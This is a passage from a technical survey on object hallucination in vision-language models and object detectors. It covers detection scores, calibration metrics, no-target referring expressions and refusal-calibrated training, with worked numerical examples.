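| Internal Confidence | Object word's probability at the visual tokens | 0.762 | no drop |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity of the object word to image patches | 0.732 | 20% |
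| GLSim | Similarity to image patches and to the end of the prompt | 0.795 | 67% |
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 0.813 | 93% |
| PAS | Attention to earlier caption words | 0.812 | 98% |
| Word position | Number of tokens before the object | 0.797 | – |
| Relative position | Position divided by caption length | 0.805 | – |

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, relative position had an AUROC of 0.846, higher than all seven scores. For two newer models, at least one score did better than relative position. SVAR reached 0.793 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.742 for relative position, and GLSim reached 0.802 for a small Gemma 4 model, compared with 0.727.

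To test whether the scores depend on an object's position or only correlate with it, the researchers edited captions from LLaVA-1.5-13B. For objects in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the earlier sentences and computed the scores again. This moves the object closer to the start of the caption but also removes information, so in a second version they replaced the earlier sentences with text unrelated to the image, which kept the object's position about the same. The last column of the table gives the share of the drop in each score that remains after subtracting the effect of the lost information. For SVAR and PAS, nearly all of the drop came from position.

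#### What happens without the image

The next test divided the hallucinations by their likely source. The researchers gave the model its own caption with a blank grey image and checked whether it still predicted the hallucinated word. If it did, the word probably came from language patterns. They compared the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a score flags many hallucinations with few false alarms. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the share of objects that are hallucinated.

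All five internal scores beat negative log-likelihood and token entropy by 0.12 to 0.24 on the language-driven hallucinations. They lost that advantage on the hallucinations that changed with the image, where the two simple scores beat some of the internal scores by up to 0.11. So if a VLM calls the bag a pouch because it misreads the picture, the internal scores may be no better at finding the error than the probability of the word.

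The researchers then kept the original captions and labels but computed every score with the grey image. A detector that checks objects against the image should then fail completely. Token entropy, negative log-likelihood and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below. SVAR and PAS barely changed for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which means they had hardly been using the image. A few scores on other VLMs responded to both position and image.

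An object's position in the caption stops helping to detect hallucinations when they come early. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, as an app for blind users might. Hallucinated objects moved towards the start of the caption, and SVAR and PAS dropped to near chance, below Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim. The researchers counted only objects that the model mentioned under both prompts, to keep the comparison fair.

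#### Which results survive

The seven scores did not include VAUQ, the Instruction Lens Score or the overthinking score. Position cannot explain the Instruction Lens results on POPE, because the replies there are "yes" or "no" and not objects at different points in a caption. The comparison is less clear on captions, where relative position had an AUROC of 0.847 for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and Lai and colleagues report 0.869 for their score. SVAR scored 0.811 for this model in one study and 0.740 in the other, so a lead of two or three points across the studies is weak evidence that one score is better.

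The labels add some noise too. Most of these studies use CHAIR's word matching to decide which objects are hallucinated. *CLOSE* (2026) points out that the official script counts the colour orange, "tied" (which it reduces to "tie") and the dog in "no dog" as objects. Chen and colleagues removed "orange" and report that the remaining noise does not change their conclusions.

Scores that are weak on their own can still improve detection when combined with others. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 5,000 other images, adding the scores in steps. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone gave an AUPRC of 0.51. Adding SVAR and PAS raised it to 0.53, then Contextual Lens and GLSim raised it to 0.61, Internal Confidence to 0.66, and the two scores based on word probabilities to 0.71. Those last two are among the weakest on their own but added as much as Internal Confidence, presumably because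 they detect different errors.

### Asking a second model to find the object

All of these scores come from the model that made the mistake. A separate object detector can instead search the image for what the VLM claimed, as in the OmniHallu system. But the wording of the query or a patch of background may also produce a high detector score.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, try to filter out such accidents by asking four times. Their detector, OWL-ViT, receives the queries "pouch", "a photo of pouch", "an image containing pouch" and "pouch in the scene". The method averages the four best scores, then checks whether the four best boxes agree. It links boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 and takes the largest linked group:

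spatial evidence = ρ × u × d

ρ is the share of the four queries in that group, and u is the average IoU between its boxes. The last factor, d, is higher when the best box clearly beats the second-best box for the same query. The final score is the square root of the average detector score times the spatial evidence, so a low value for either pulls it down.

Suppose the best box scores 0.3 for every query and the second-best scores 0.1, which makes d about 0.79. If three of the four boxes lie on the bag (ρ = 0.75) with an average IoU of 0.8 (u = 0.8), the spatial evidence is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.79, or about 0.48, and the final score is 0.38. If the four boxes lie in four different places, ρ is 0.25 and the method also sets u to 0.25, so the final score falls to 0.12 even though the detector scores are the same.

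For yes-or-no questions, the result adjusts how strongly the VLM favours "yes" or "no" but doesn't replace the VLM's own judgement. In captions, the method deletes or neutralises mentions of objects that score below a threshold. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mention an object absent from the image (CHAIR-s) fell from 49.4% to 32.8%. The table shows accuracy on POPE, averaged over three image collections.

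| Model | Random: before / after | Popular: before / after | Adversarial: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.3% / 88.5% | 84.8% / 86.6% | 79.9% / 83.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 80.3% / 88.1% | 71.8% / 84.6% | 67.8% / 80.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 76.1% / 85.8% | 70.5% / 83.7% | 64.8% / 77.2% |

The check made results worse in only one case, LLaVA-1.5 on the random questions, about 90% of which the model had already answered correctly. Ren and colleagues suggest that the detector gave weak support to objects that were really there, so some correct "yes" answers became "no". In a caption, the same mistake deletes a real object. CHAIR does not penalise omissions, so the lower CHAIR-s does not show how often this happened.

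Wrongly rejecting real objects matters more as the VLM improves. Suppose a detector rejects 80% of absent objects and 10% of real ones. If 200 of 1,000 claimed objects are absent, the detector removes 160 hallucinations and 80 real objects. If a better VLM hallucinates only 50 of the 1,000, the same detector removes 40 hallucinations and 95 real objects. A developer who upgrades the VLM would therefore need to retest the detector and its threshold.

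The detector can also make the same error as the VLM. All four queries contain the word "pouch", so if OWL-ViT detects the canvas bag as a pouch, it will probably do so for all four queries and in the same place. The method will then count the matching boxes as strong evidence for the wrong answer.

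## False detections and the confidence scores of object detectors

A separate object detector can check a VLM's claims, but detectors also output bounding boxes for objects that are not in the image. Each box has a score, which people usually read as the detector's confidence. A false box with a high score is therefore the detector's equivalent of an overconfident hallucination, although not every false box is a hallucination.

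### Which false detections are hallucinations?

In a test of a detector, a box counts as a false positive if it matches no annotated object of the same class. The table shows five boxes that a detector might draw in the bag photograph, all of which would count as false positives.

| Box | Type of error | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| "Bag" on an empty part of the bench | Background taken for an object | Yes |
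| "Pouch" around the canvas bag | Wrong class | Yes |
| A second "bag" box around the same bag | Duplicate | No, unless someone counts boxes to count bags |
| "Strap" where a strap would be, on a bag without one | Absent part "found" where it ought to be | Yes |
| "Bag" around a second bag that the annotator overlooked | Missing label | No |

Missing labels can distort results considerably. In two of the waste datasets that Bekhouche and colleagues used, waste in the background can lack a label even if it resembles the labelled items, so a detector loses points for correctly detecting it.

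The number of hallucinations also depends on the score threshold. Grounding DINO scores 900 boxes for every image, but the user never sees most of them. A threshold of 0.25 removes a "bag" box on the empty bench if its score is 0.02, but keeps the box if its score is 0.8, and the user would then take it for a real bag.

### Bicycle parts that are not there

Photographs of bicycles provided early evidence that context can lead a detector to draw a false box. *Hallucination in Object Detection* (Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert, 2021) describes DelftBikes, a set of 10,000 bicycle photographs with 22 parts in each labelled as intact, damaged, absent or occluded. If a part was absent or occluded, the annotators drew a box where it would most likely be. The researchers trained three detectors on only the intact and damaged parts, then counted how often each one reported the missing parts.

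| Detector | Present parts found (IoU at least 0.5) | Missing parts reported near the expected place (IoU at least 0.1) | Missing parts reported anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 83% | 28% | 32% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 62% | 79% |
| YOLOv3 | 83% | 64% | 77% |

Some of the false boxes were well placed. RetinaNet and YOLOv3 falsely detected about 20% of the missing parts with an IoU of at least 0.5, and Faster R-CNN did so for 14%. The bicycles all have a similar pose, so a detector can predict the position of a saddle from the rest of the frame.

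The standard test did not reveal this problem because it left out the missing parts. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet had similar average precision, although RetinaNet falsely detected more than twice as many missing parts. A network that listed the parts in each photograph without drawing boxes did about as well as Faster R-CNN. It listed 91% of the present parts but also 32% of the missing ones, so the error does not depend on drawing boxes.

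These percentages somewhat overstate hallucination because "missing" includes occluded parts, which make up about 42% of the group. A saddle under a plastic bag is still on the bicycle, so a box around the saddle is arguably correct. The paper also gives no score threshold for these counts, so some of the difference between detectors may come from boxes with low scores.

### Objects that have no class of their own

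A detector trained on a fixed list of classes will encounter objects outside that list. For *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 3,772 images in 50 categories and made sure that no image contained any of COCO's 80 kinds of object. Any COCO label on these images is therefore wrong. Detectors often labelled dugongs, which are marine mammals, as bears. The scoring program treats this as a background error because COCO has no class for dugongs, although most people would call it a wrong class.

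The researchers added the images to COCO's 5,000 validation images and measured average precision again. The boxes on the original images did not change, so any drop came from false boxes on the added images. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, average precision fell from 72.8 to 65.0 for RT-DETR, from 72.8 to 65.7 for YOLOv9-E and from 77.2 to 74.4 for DINO.

A false box lowers average precision only if it scores higher than some correct boxes. To see how much high scores mattered, Liu and colleagues removed YOLOv9-E's boxes that scored above 0.3 from the added images. Average precision over a range of IoU thresholds then rose from 50.2 to 54.5, compared with 55.6 on COCO alone. So the boxes above 0.3 caused about four fifths of the drop in average precision.

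COCO-FP includes only images for which one detector, Co-DETR, had produced a false box with a score above 0.3, so it does not measure how often detectors make such errors in ordinary use. Other detectors also failed on these images, which shows that detectors share some of their errors. Using one detector to check another can therefore miss errors that both make.

### Searching for people in forests without any

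In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four open-vocabulary detectors on a task where false alarms can waste a rescue team's time. Their test images include 4,400 forest scenes without people. Of these, 4,220 contain belongings the researchers placed there, such as jackets and bags, and the other 180 contain no belongings.

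The detectors received one of two queries. The first named only "person", and the second also named clothes, hat, shoes, gloves and bag. The table gives the number of false "person" boxes per image at a threshold of 0.25, before and after fine-tuning on forest images with the longer query.

| Detector | Before: "person" only | Before: longer query | After: "person" only | After: longer query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
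| GLIP | 20.44 | 20.79 | 6.34 | 0.72 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| OWLv2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the longer query and no fine-tuning, GLIP reported at least one person in every image, OmDet-Turbo in 43% of images and Grounding DINO in 27%. Yet all four detectors had similar average precision for people on the full test set, between 54.3 and 58.0. GLIP reached 56.8 despite falsely detecting about 21 people per empty scene because its detections of real people tended to have higher confidence scores than its false detections.

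A threshold of 0.25 is not equally strict for every detector. OWLv2's scores are low in general, which helps explain why it had no false positives at that threshold. At 0.5, OWLv2 without fine-tuning detected none of the real people in the test set, although it had the highest average precision of the four detectors. GLIP still had the most false positives at 0.5. Comparing false positives at a threshold of zero is meaningless, because the count mostly reflects the test's limit of 100 boxes per image.

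#### Why naming other objects helps

If "person" is the only name in the query, a detector has no other label for a jacket on the ground. With this short query, 74% of the false "person" detections from Grounding DINO without fine-tuning were boxes on belongings. Adding the names of the belongings to the query reduced these false detections from 2,936 to 983, which suggests that the detector then labelled many of the belongings correctly or gave them a lower "person" score.

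Relabelling cannot explain the whole reduction in false positives. For the fine-tuned GLIP, the longer query removed about 25,000 false detections of people, but only about 4,000 of them had been on belongings. GLIP, OmDet-Turbo and Grounding DINO combine the whole query with the image before scoring any boxes, so an extra name can change the score for "person" anywhere in the image. OWLv2 processes each name separately, and its false positives were the same for both queries.

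A longer query can also make a detector miss real people. At a threshold of 0.5, OmDet-Turbo without fine-tuning missed up to 36% of the people it had found with the query "person" alone, depending on which names Kim and colleagues added. After fine-tuning, it missed at most 2.3%.

Adding names to the query did not help reliably on COCO-FP either. When Liu and colleagues added the names of the 50 confusing categories, average precision rose by 0.7 points for YOLO-World-X without COCO training but fell by 4.1 points for Grounding DINO-B. Grounding DINO-B lost a similar amount on ordinary COCO images, so the longer list seems to have harmed its detection in general. A developer would need to test the exact query and threshold together, on images that resemble those from the planned searches. Belongings were present in 96% of the empty scenes here, far more than a drone would normally find in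 a forest.

### Measuring whether box scores are too high

Judging whether a detector's confidence score of 0.9 is justified requires more than counting false positives. For answers to questions, expected calibration error groups the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, adapted this measure to detectors by replacing accuracy with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object. They could not include objects the detector missed, because these have no box or score.

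Their measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). A later variant, the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE), also takes into account how well the matching boxes fit. Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, give both formulas:

D-ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |precision(b) − confidence(b)|

LaECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |precision(b) × IoU(b) − confidence(b)|

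Here n(b) is the number of boxes in bin b, N is the total number of boxes, and IoU(b) is the mean IoU of the matching boxes in the bin. LaECE applies the formula to each class separately and averages the results.

Suppose a bin holds 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, and 80 of them match a real object. Those 80 have a mean IoU of 0.75. The precision is 0.80, so the gap for D-ECE is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. For LaECE, the target is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so the gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

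The two measures require different scores. Giving these boxes a score of 0.8 would remove the D-ECE gap but leave a LaECE gap of 0.20. A score of 0.6 would remove the LaECE gap but make the detector underconfident by D-ECE. No single score removes both gaps unless all matching boxes fit perfectly or no boxes match.

Popordanoska and colleagues treat both measures as special cases of a general definition, in which a function converts a box's IoU into a degree of correctness. One such function gives no credit at an IoU of 0.5 or less, full credit at 1, and proportional credit in between. Under this function, the 80 matching boxes would receive half credit on average, which lowers the target to 0.40 and widens the gap to 0.50. The same 100 boxes can therefore be overconfident by 10, 30 or 50 points, depending on the measure. Lane (2025) counts 82 major calibration measures in *A comprehensive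 review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, including a separate family for object detection, so a calibration figure means little without the name of the measure.

Even D-ECE depends on the IoU a box needs to count as a match. For Faster R-CNN, Küppers and colleagues found an error of 19.2% at a required IoU of 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75. The boxes and scores were the same, but fewer boxes counted as correct at the higher threshold. Replacing each score with the precision observed for similar scores on other images reduced both errors to about 0.9%. That correction did not account for a box's position, although the error grew towards the edges of the image. A pedestrian stepping into view from the side could therefore get a less trustworthy score than one in the middle of the road.

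### Accounting for objects the detector misses

A detector can have a good D-ECE or LaECE even if it misses nearly every object. Suppose a set of photographs shows 1,000 bags, and a detector finds only ten of them, each with a score of 0.99. All ten boxes are correct, so its D-ECE is 0.01.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) shows why this is a particular problem for detection transformers. These detectors return a fixed number of boxes per image, often several hundred. In training, an algorithm matches exactly one box to each real object, and the detector learns to label all the other boxes as background. So for a clearly visible bag, the detector might return one box with a score of 0.95 and several with scores near zero, even if they also fit the bag well.

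A low score can therefore mean either that the detection is uncertain or that the box duplicates another box around an obvious object. During training, the matching algorithm uses the annotations to tell these cases apart, but a user has only the scores.

The training also affects how high the scores are. Background boxes vastly outnumber objects, so developers often give them less weight in the training loss. For a box that the algorithm matches to an object with probability P, Park and colleagues derive the probability of "some object" that minimises the loss:

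p = P / (P + w × (1 − P))

Here w is the weight of the background, for example 0.1. If the box has a 50% chance of a match, the formula gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91. At a 10% chance, it gives 0.53. Reducing the background's weight can train a detector to overstate the chance of a match. The derivation assumes an image with a single object and this loss, so it does not predict the scores of every detection transformer.

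#### Object-level calibration error

Park and colleagues' alternative, the object-level calibration error (OCE), starts from the real objects instead of the boxes. For each object, it takes all the boxes above the score threshold that overlap the object sufficiently, and averages their class probabilities. It then computes a Brier score over all classes:

error for one object = Σ (y(c) − p(c))²

Here y(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p(c) is the average probability of class c. An object with no overlapping box gets an error of 1. OCE is the mean error over all objects. The researchers use IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. The table shows four possible results for the canvas bag.

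| Boxes kept around the bag | Average probabilities | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One box with "bag" at 0.9 | "bag" 0.9 | 0.01 |
| The same box and another with "bag" at 0.1 | "bag" 0.5 | 0.25 |
| None | – | 1 |
| One box with "pouch" at 0.9 | "bag" 0, "pouch" 0.9 | 1.81 |

OCE therefore penalises both a threshold so low that it lets in low-scoring duplicates and one so high that it removes real objects. It also penalises a confident wrong class more than a missed object. For the detector Cal-DETR on COCO images, average precision was best with a threshold near 0, while D-ECE and LaECE were best with one near 1. OCE was best at about 0.3, a value that many earlier studies had assumed. But the best threshold for another detector, UP-DETR, was about 0.5, so a value that suits one model may not suit another.

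OCE also has a serious gap, because it averages over real objects and so is unaffected by a false box on an empty part of the image. In the forest scenes, GLIP's false detections of people on bare ground would leave OCE unchanged. OCE is useful for choosing a threshold that keeps real objects, but detecting hallucinated ones requires a companion measure, such as false positives per image.

The boxes below the threshold can still help identify unreliable images. Park and colleagues subtracted a multiple of these boxes' average score from the average score of the boxes above the threshold. Across four detectors, the result correlated with average precision on individual COCO images at 0.59 to 0.66, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 when using only the boxes with scores above 0.3. On foggy street scenes, where a driver would need the warning more, the combined score's correlation fell to between 0.28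 and 0.35.

### When a VLM returns boxes without scores

VLMs usually write boxes without scores, so neither D-ECE nor OCE applies to them directly. Average precision also needs the boxes to be ranked. Suppose a photograph shows two bags, and a VLM writes four boxes, two correct and two false. If the correct boxes rank first, average precision is 1. If the false boxes rank first, precision is 1/3 after the first correct box and 2/4 after the second. For each level of recall, the usual calculation takes the highest precision at that level or any higher one, so average precision is 0.5.

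Giving every box a score of 1.0 does not solve this problem, because the program must still put tied boxes in some order. It might use the order in which the VLM wrote them, which need not reflect confidence. The same four boxes could score anywhere from 0.5 to 1, depending on their order.

One remedy is to use measures that do not need a ranking. In WasteBench, Bekhouche and colleagues evaluated two VLMs, Florence-2-Base and Qwen3-VL-2B, by precision, recall and F1. Recall is the share of real objects that the model found, and F1 combines it with precision:

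F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example with two bags, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67 whatever the order of the boxes. F1 weights a false box and a missed object equally. If false alarms are worse than missed objects, or the reverse, it is more useful to report precision and recall separately.

Comparing VLMs with detectors is still difficult because the detectors need a confidence threshold. The forest results suggest that WasteBench's single threshold of 0.25 can be strict for one detector and lenient for another. A detector that performs worse than a VLM at 0.25 might outperform it at a threshold chosen on separate images.

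### Adding scores to a VLM's boxes

The other remedy is to obtain a score for each box. In *DetPO*, Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) tried three kinds of score with a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They used 20 image collections, including aerial photographs, X-rays and sports scenes, with ten labelled examples per class.

DetPO (Detection Prompt Optimization) first improves the description of each class in the prompt. The VLM looks for objects of that class in the labelled examples, and a program picks out the worst false positive and the worst missed object. The VLM then compares each with a correctly detected object and rewrites the description. For "soft plastic", for instance, it added that the material lacks a rigid structure. The process repeats several times, and the researchers keep the description that works best on separate validation images.

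With the new prompt, the researchers also ask the VLM to state a score from 0 to 1 for each box, a form of verbalised confidence. The second option is to use a separate image-text model, SigLIP 2, to measure how similar the contents of the box are to the class name. The third is self-evaluated confidence, for which the researchers draw one box on the image and ask the VLM whether the box contains the object. They calculate the score as for P(true), with "Yes" and "No" in place of "True" and "False".

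| Prompt and score | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, every box scored 1.0 | 11.9 |
| Improved prompt, stated score | 19.4 |
| Improved prompt, image-text similarity | 16.4 |
| Improved prompt, yes-or-no probability | 21.6 |

Part of the increase from 11.9 to 19.4 may come from the prompt, which changed at the same time, rather than from the stated scores. The last three rows are a fairer test because they rank the same boxes in different ways. The yes-or-no probability worked best, and image-text similarity did worse than asking the VLM for a number. On documents, similarity lowered average precision from 18.6 to 13.4, while the yes-or-no probability raised it to 25.2.

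The yes-or-no probability also beat stated scores for three other Qwen models, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Seifi and colleagues likewise found that P(true) ranked errors in written answers better than stated confidence did. However, using the yes-or-no probability for detection requires an extra query for every box and access to token probabilities. Gemini 3 Pro does not provide these probabilities, so Gare and colleagues had Qwen3-VL score Gemini's boxes instead.

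Better scores did not remove all the hallucinations. In one collection of images of fishplates, the metal bars that join railway rails, Qwen3-VL called 98% of the sound fishplates defective when given the original prompt. Even with the improved prompt and the yes-or-no scores, it recognised at most 12% of them as sound. In a broader analysis of errors, the yes-or-no scores reduced false positives but increased missed objects, probably because some correct boxes received low scores.

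### Better average precision does not show better calibration

The gain of 2.2 points in average precision that Gare and colleagues report for the yes-or-no method is evidence of better ranking, although they describe the method as calibrating the VLM's confidence. Like AUROC, average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 21.6 if all the scores were halved.

Calibration can improve without any change in average precision, because corrections such as Platt scaling keep the scores in the same order. A VLM that gave every box the same score could be well calibrated, but its scores would be useless for finding hallucinated objects.

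A higher average precision means that correct boxes tend to rank above false ones, which is what a developer needs to choose a threshold. The developer would still have to collect boxes with a yes-or-no probability of 0.9 and count how many match a real object to find out whether that score means a 90% chance that the box is right.

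## Boxes for objects that are not in the image

Suppose someone asks a VLM to locate "the hat on the bench" in the bag photograph, which shows no hat. The right answer is a refusal, such as "None" or an empty list, but many VLMs return a box. The box is a hallucination wherever it is, because it implies that the hat exists. VLMs usually output boxes without confidence scores, so the user gets no warning that the box may be wrong.

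A referring expression is a phrase meant to pick out something in an image, and a no-target expression is one that matches nothing in the image. gRefCOCO, the most widely used dataset with both, has phrases that refer to one object, several or none. Its annotators had to write no-target phrases that relate to the image, which rules out easy cases such as asking for a giraffe in a photograph of a kitchen. They could also borrow misleading phrases from other images.

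### Why standard tests hide the failure

In older tests such as RefCOCO, every phrase has a target, so a model loses no points by never refusing. An answer counts as correct only if it is a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, so a refusal always scores zero, while even a random box might overlap the target.

In *VIRO*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B on photographs of people. The model found 94.7% of the targets that were present but refused only 3.1% of the phrases that had no target. When the researchers added a line to the prompt telling it to return an empty list if there was no object, refusals rose to 47.3% and correct boxes fell to 91.7%. Some of the failure therefore came from a prompt that did not mention refusal, but even with the added line the model drew a box for more than half of the absent targets.

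A test with no-target phrases needs two measures:

present accuracy = correct boxes / phrases with a target

absent accuracy = refusals / phrases without a target

Neither measure shows how likely a returned box is to be correct, because that also depends on how often the target is absent. Suppose model A finds 90% of present targets, draws a wrong box for the other 10%, and refuses 5% of no-target phrases. Model B finds 80% of present targets, wrongly refuses 10% and draws a wrong box for the other 10%, but it refuses 80% of no-target phrases. If 100 of 1,000 phrases have no target, model A returns 810 correct boxes, 90 wrong boxes for present targets and 95 boxes for absent ones, so 81% of its boxes are correct.

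| Share of phrases without a target | Model A: returned boxes that are right | Model B: returned boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 89% |
| 10% | 81% | 87% |
| 50% | 46% | 73% |
| 90% | 9% | 30% |

Model A scores ten points higher on a standard test. But if a robot used it to search a building for a bag, about nine in ten of model A's boxes would be false, because most of the rooms the robot saw would not contain the bag.

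### Descriptions that are almost right

*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) made refusal harder by using descriptions with small errors. Of its 1,005 items, 204 require telling similar objects apart, 300 require spatial reasoning, 300 involve tiny or partly hidden objects, and 201 have no correct box. For these 201 items, software drew boxes around objects in crowded photographs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash described each boxed object. Annotators then introduced an error about the object's appearance, its parts, the writing on it or its state, so that the description no longer fitted anything in the picture.

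The prompt included instructions to make sure every detail was accurate and to output a null box if nothing matched. Even so, 16 of the 25 models scored 0% on the rejection items when they answered without reasoning first. The highest score was 7.0%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-VL-235B, the best model overall, was right on 45.1% of all items but on none of the rejection items.

The descriptions are hard but not impossible for people. In a check of 100 items, people correctly judged 91 of them. The published figures imply that they rejected 45 of the 51 faulty descriptions and wrongly rejected three of the 49 valid ones. (The paper seems to have swapped precision and recall here.)

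Reasoning before answering raised the rejection scores of seven models to between 1.5% and 9.5%. Li and colleagues also sampled 16 answers per item from the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B at a temperature of 0.7. On average, only 5.7% of the answers to rejection items were refusals, so a vote among the 16 would usually have returned a box. The score rose to 15.9% when a second copy of the model compared the answers and their reasoning and picked the best, but only to 11.0% when it saw the final answers alone. The reasoning evidently contained useful information about the mismatch that the coordinates did not.

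### Do newer models refuse more often?

In February 2026, Li and colleagues' leaderboard listed no models newer than those in their paper, so the evidence on later models comes from other datasets. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B before and after fine-tuning it separately on each of three datasets. In the table, single-target scores also fall if the model draws extra boxes.

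| Dataset | No target: before / after | Single target: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| gRefCOCO, people | 27.2% / 89.4% | 90.4% / 73.9% |
| gRefCOCO, other objects | 14.8% / 83.8% | 83.3% / 75.1% |
| RoboRefIt, robot scenes, test A | 63.0% / 96.1% | 79.0% / 91.9% |
| RoboRefIt, robot scenes, test B | 64.8% / 94.7% | 81.4% / 87.6% |
| Ref-ZOM, everyday scenes | 64.9% / 99.2% | 86.2% / 83.8% |

Even a recent model can be very poor at refusing to draw a box for an absent object. On gRefCOCO, learning to refuse lowered the model's score on single targets by 8 to 17 points. But on robot scenes its refusal and single-target scores both improved, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Perhaps the model had more to learn about those scenes, and it gained more from practice in locating objects than it lost from its new tendency to refuse.

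In the same paper, an unchanged Qwen3.5-9B guides a trainable copy of Grounding DINO. On gRefCOCO's pictures of people, this system scored 86.0% on no-target phrases and 84.0% on single targets, so it kept far more of the original accuracy than the fine-tuned VLM did.

Absent accuracy depends so heavily on the test that we can learn little about a model from a single figure. Qwen3-VL-4B refused between 70% and 77% of gRefCOCO's no-target phrases in a test described below, but none of the faulty descriptions in *GroundingME*. The two tests use different phrases and different prompts, and the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B show that the prompt can make a large difference.

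### Adding negative examples to the training data

Models may box absent objects because their training data contains few refusals. To test this, Li and colleagues took 30,000 ordinary phrases from RefCOCOg, a RefCOCO variant with longer phrases, and edited them to make 30,000 phrases that match no object in the image. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B separately on five mixtures of the two sets, each with 30,000 examples.

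With two negative examples for every positive one, the model's score on the rejection items in *GroundingME* rose from 0% to 27.9%. But its accuracy on the other items fell from 38.8% to about 25.5%, and its total score fell from 31.0% to 26.0%. That mixture also contained the fewest positive examples, which may explain some of the loss.

The gain also transferred poorly, because the model had largely learned to recognise the kind of negative it was trained on. After training with one negative for every eight positives, it refused 83.5% of newly edited RefCOCOg phrases but only 3.5% of the faulty descriptions in *GroundingME*.

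### Refusal-calibrated training

Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, tried to teach refusal with a smaller loss on present targets. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a request, a program rewards each one, and training makes the better ones more likely. Their starting point was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

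advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

(GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation.) Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes eight boxes for the phrase "the hat on the bench" and all eight are wrong. Each earns zero, so the mean and every advantage are zero, and the model learns nothing from this phrase.

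The refusal-calibrated version, RC-GRPO, avoids this problem. If none of the answers is a refusal, it makes the model generate "There are none" and includes that answer in the group. With one refusal and seven boxes, the refusal gets a reward of 1 and each box gets 0, so the mean is 0.125. The refusal then has an advantage of 0.875 and each box has −0.125, so training favours refusing.

That alone could teach the model to refuse every request, since refusing is easier than drawing an accurate box. The rewards therefore depend on whether the target is in the image.

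| Answer | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Box with an IoU of at least 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Any other box | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | −1 | 1 |

The method also multiplies all advantages for no-target phrases by 0.5. A simplified calculation, which ignores the comparison within groups, shows how these settings work together. Let u be the probability that the target is absent, c the probability that a box is right if the target is present, and w the weight of no-target phrases. Training favours a refusal if

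w × u > (1 + c) × (1 − u)

If c is 0.8 and w is 1, refusing is the better choice when the chance that the target is absent exceeds 64%. Halving w raises this threshold to 78%. If wrongful refusals scored 0 instead of −1, the threshold with w at 1 would be 44%.

A second stage rewards explanations. A correct refusal earns 0.2, plus 0.5 if the explanation mentions the wrong detail and 0.3 if it mentions the right one. For "the bag under the bench", the model would earn the full reward by pointing out that the bag is on the bench, not under it. The scoring program only searches for the words, so a high reward does not prove that the explanation caused the refusal. Human raters scored the explanations 3.71 out of 5 for faithfulness to the image, compared with 2.90 for those of a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

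#### How much accuracy on present targets is lost?

Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 present and 1,000 absent targets from FineCops-Ref, a dataset whose negatives come from small edits to phrases and images. The table compares training methods for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the FineCops-Ref test set, which has three present targets for every absent one. The last column is the unweighted average of present and absent accuracy.

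| Training | Present | Absent | Overall, 3:1 mix | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4% | 39.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| Fine-tuning that discourages wrongful refusals | 69.8% | 47.6% | 64.3% | 58.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 60.9% | 74.8% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 47.7% | 89.7% | 58.2% | 68.7% |
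| RC-GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 65.4% |

RC-GRPO lost 4.0 points on present targets, while direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) lost 12.7, GRPO lost 16.7 and supervised fine-tuning lost 43.5. Only the fine-tuning that discouraged wrongful refusals did slightly better on present targets, but it refused far fewer absent ones.

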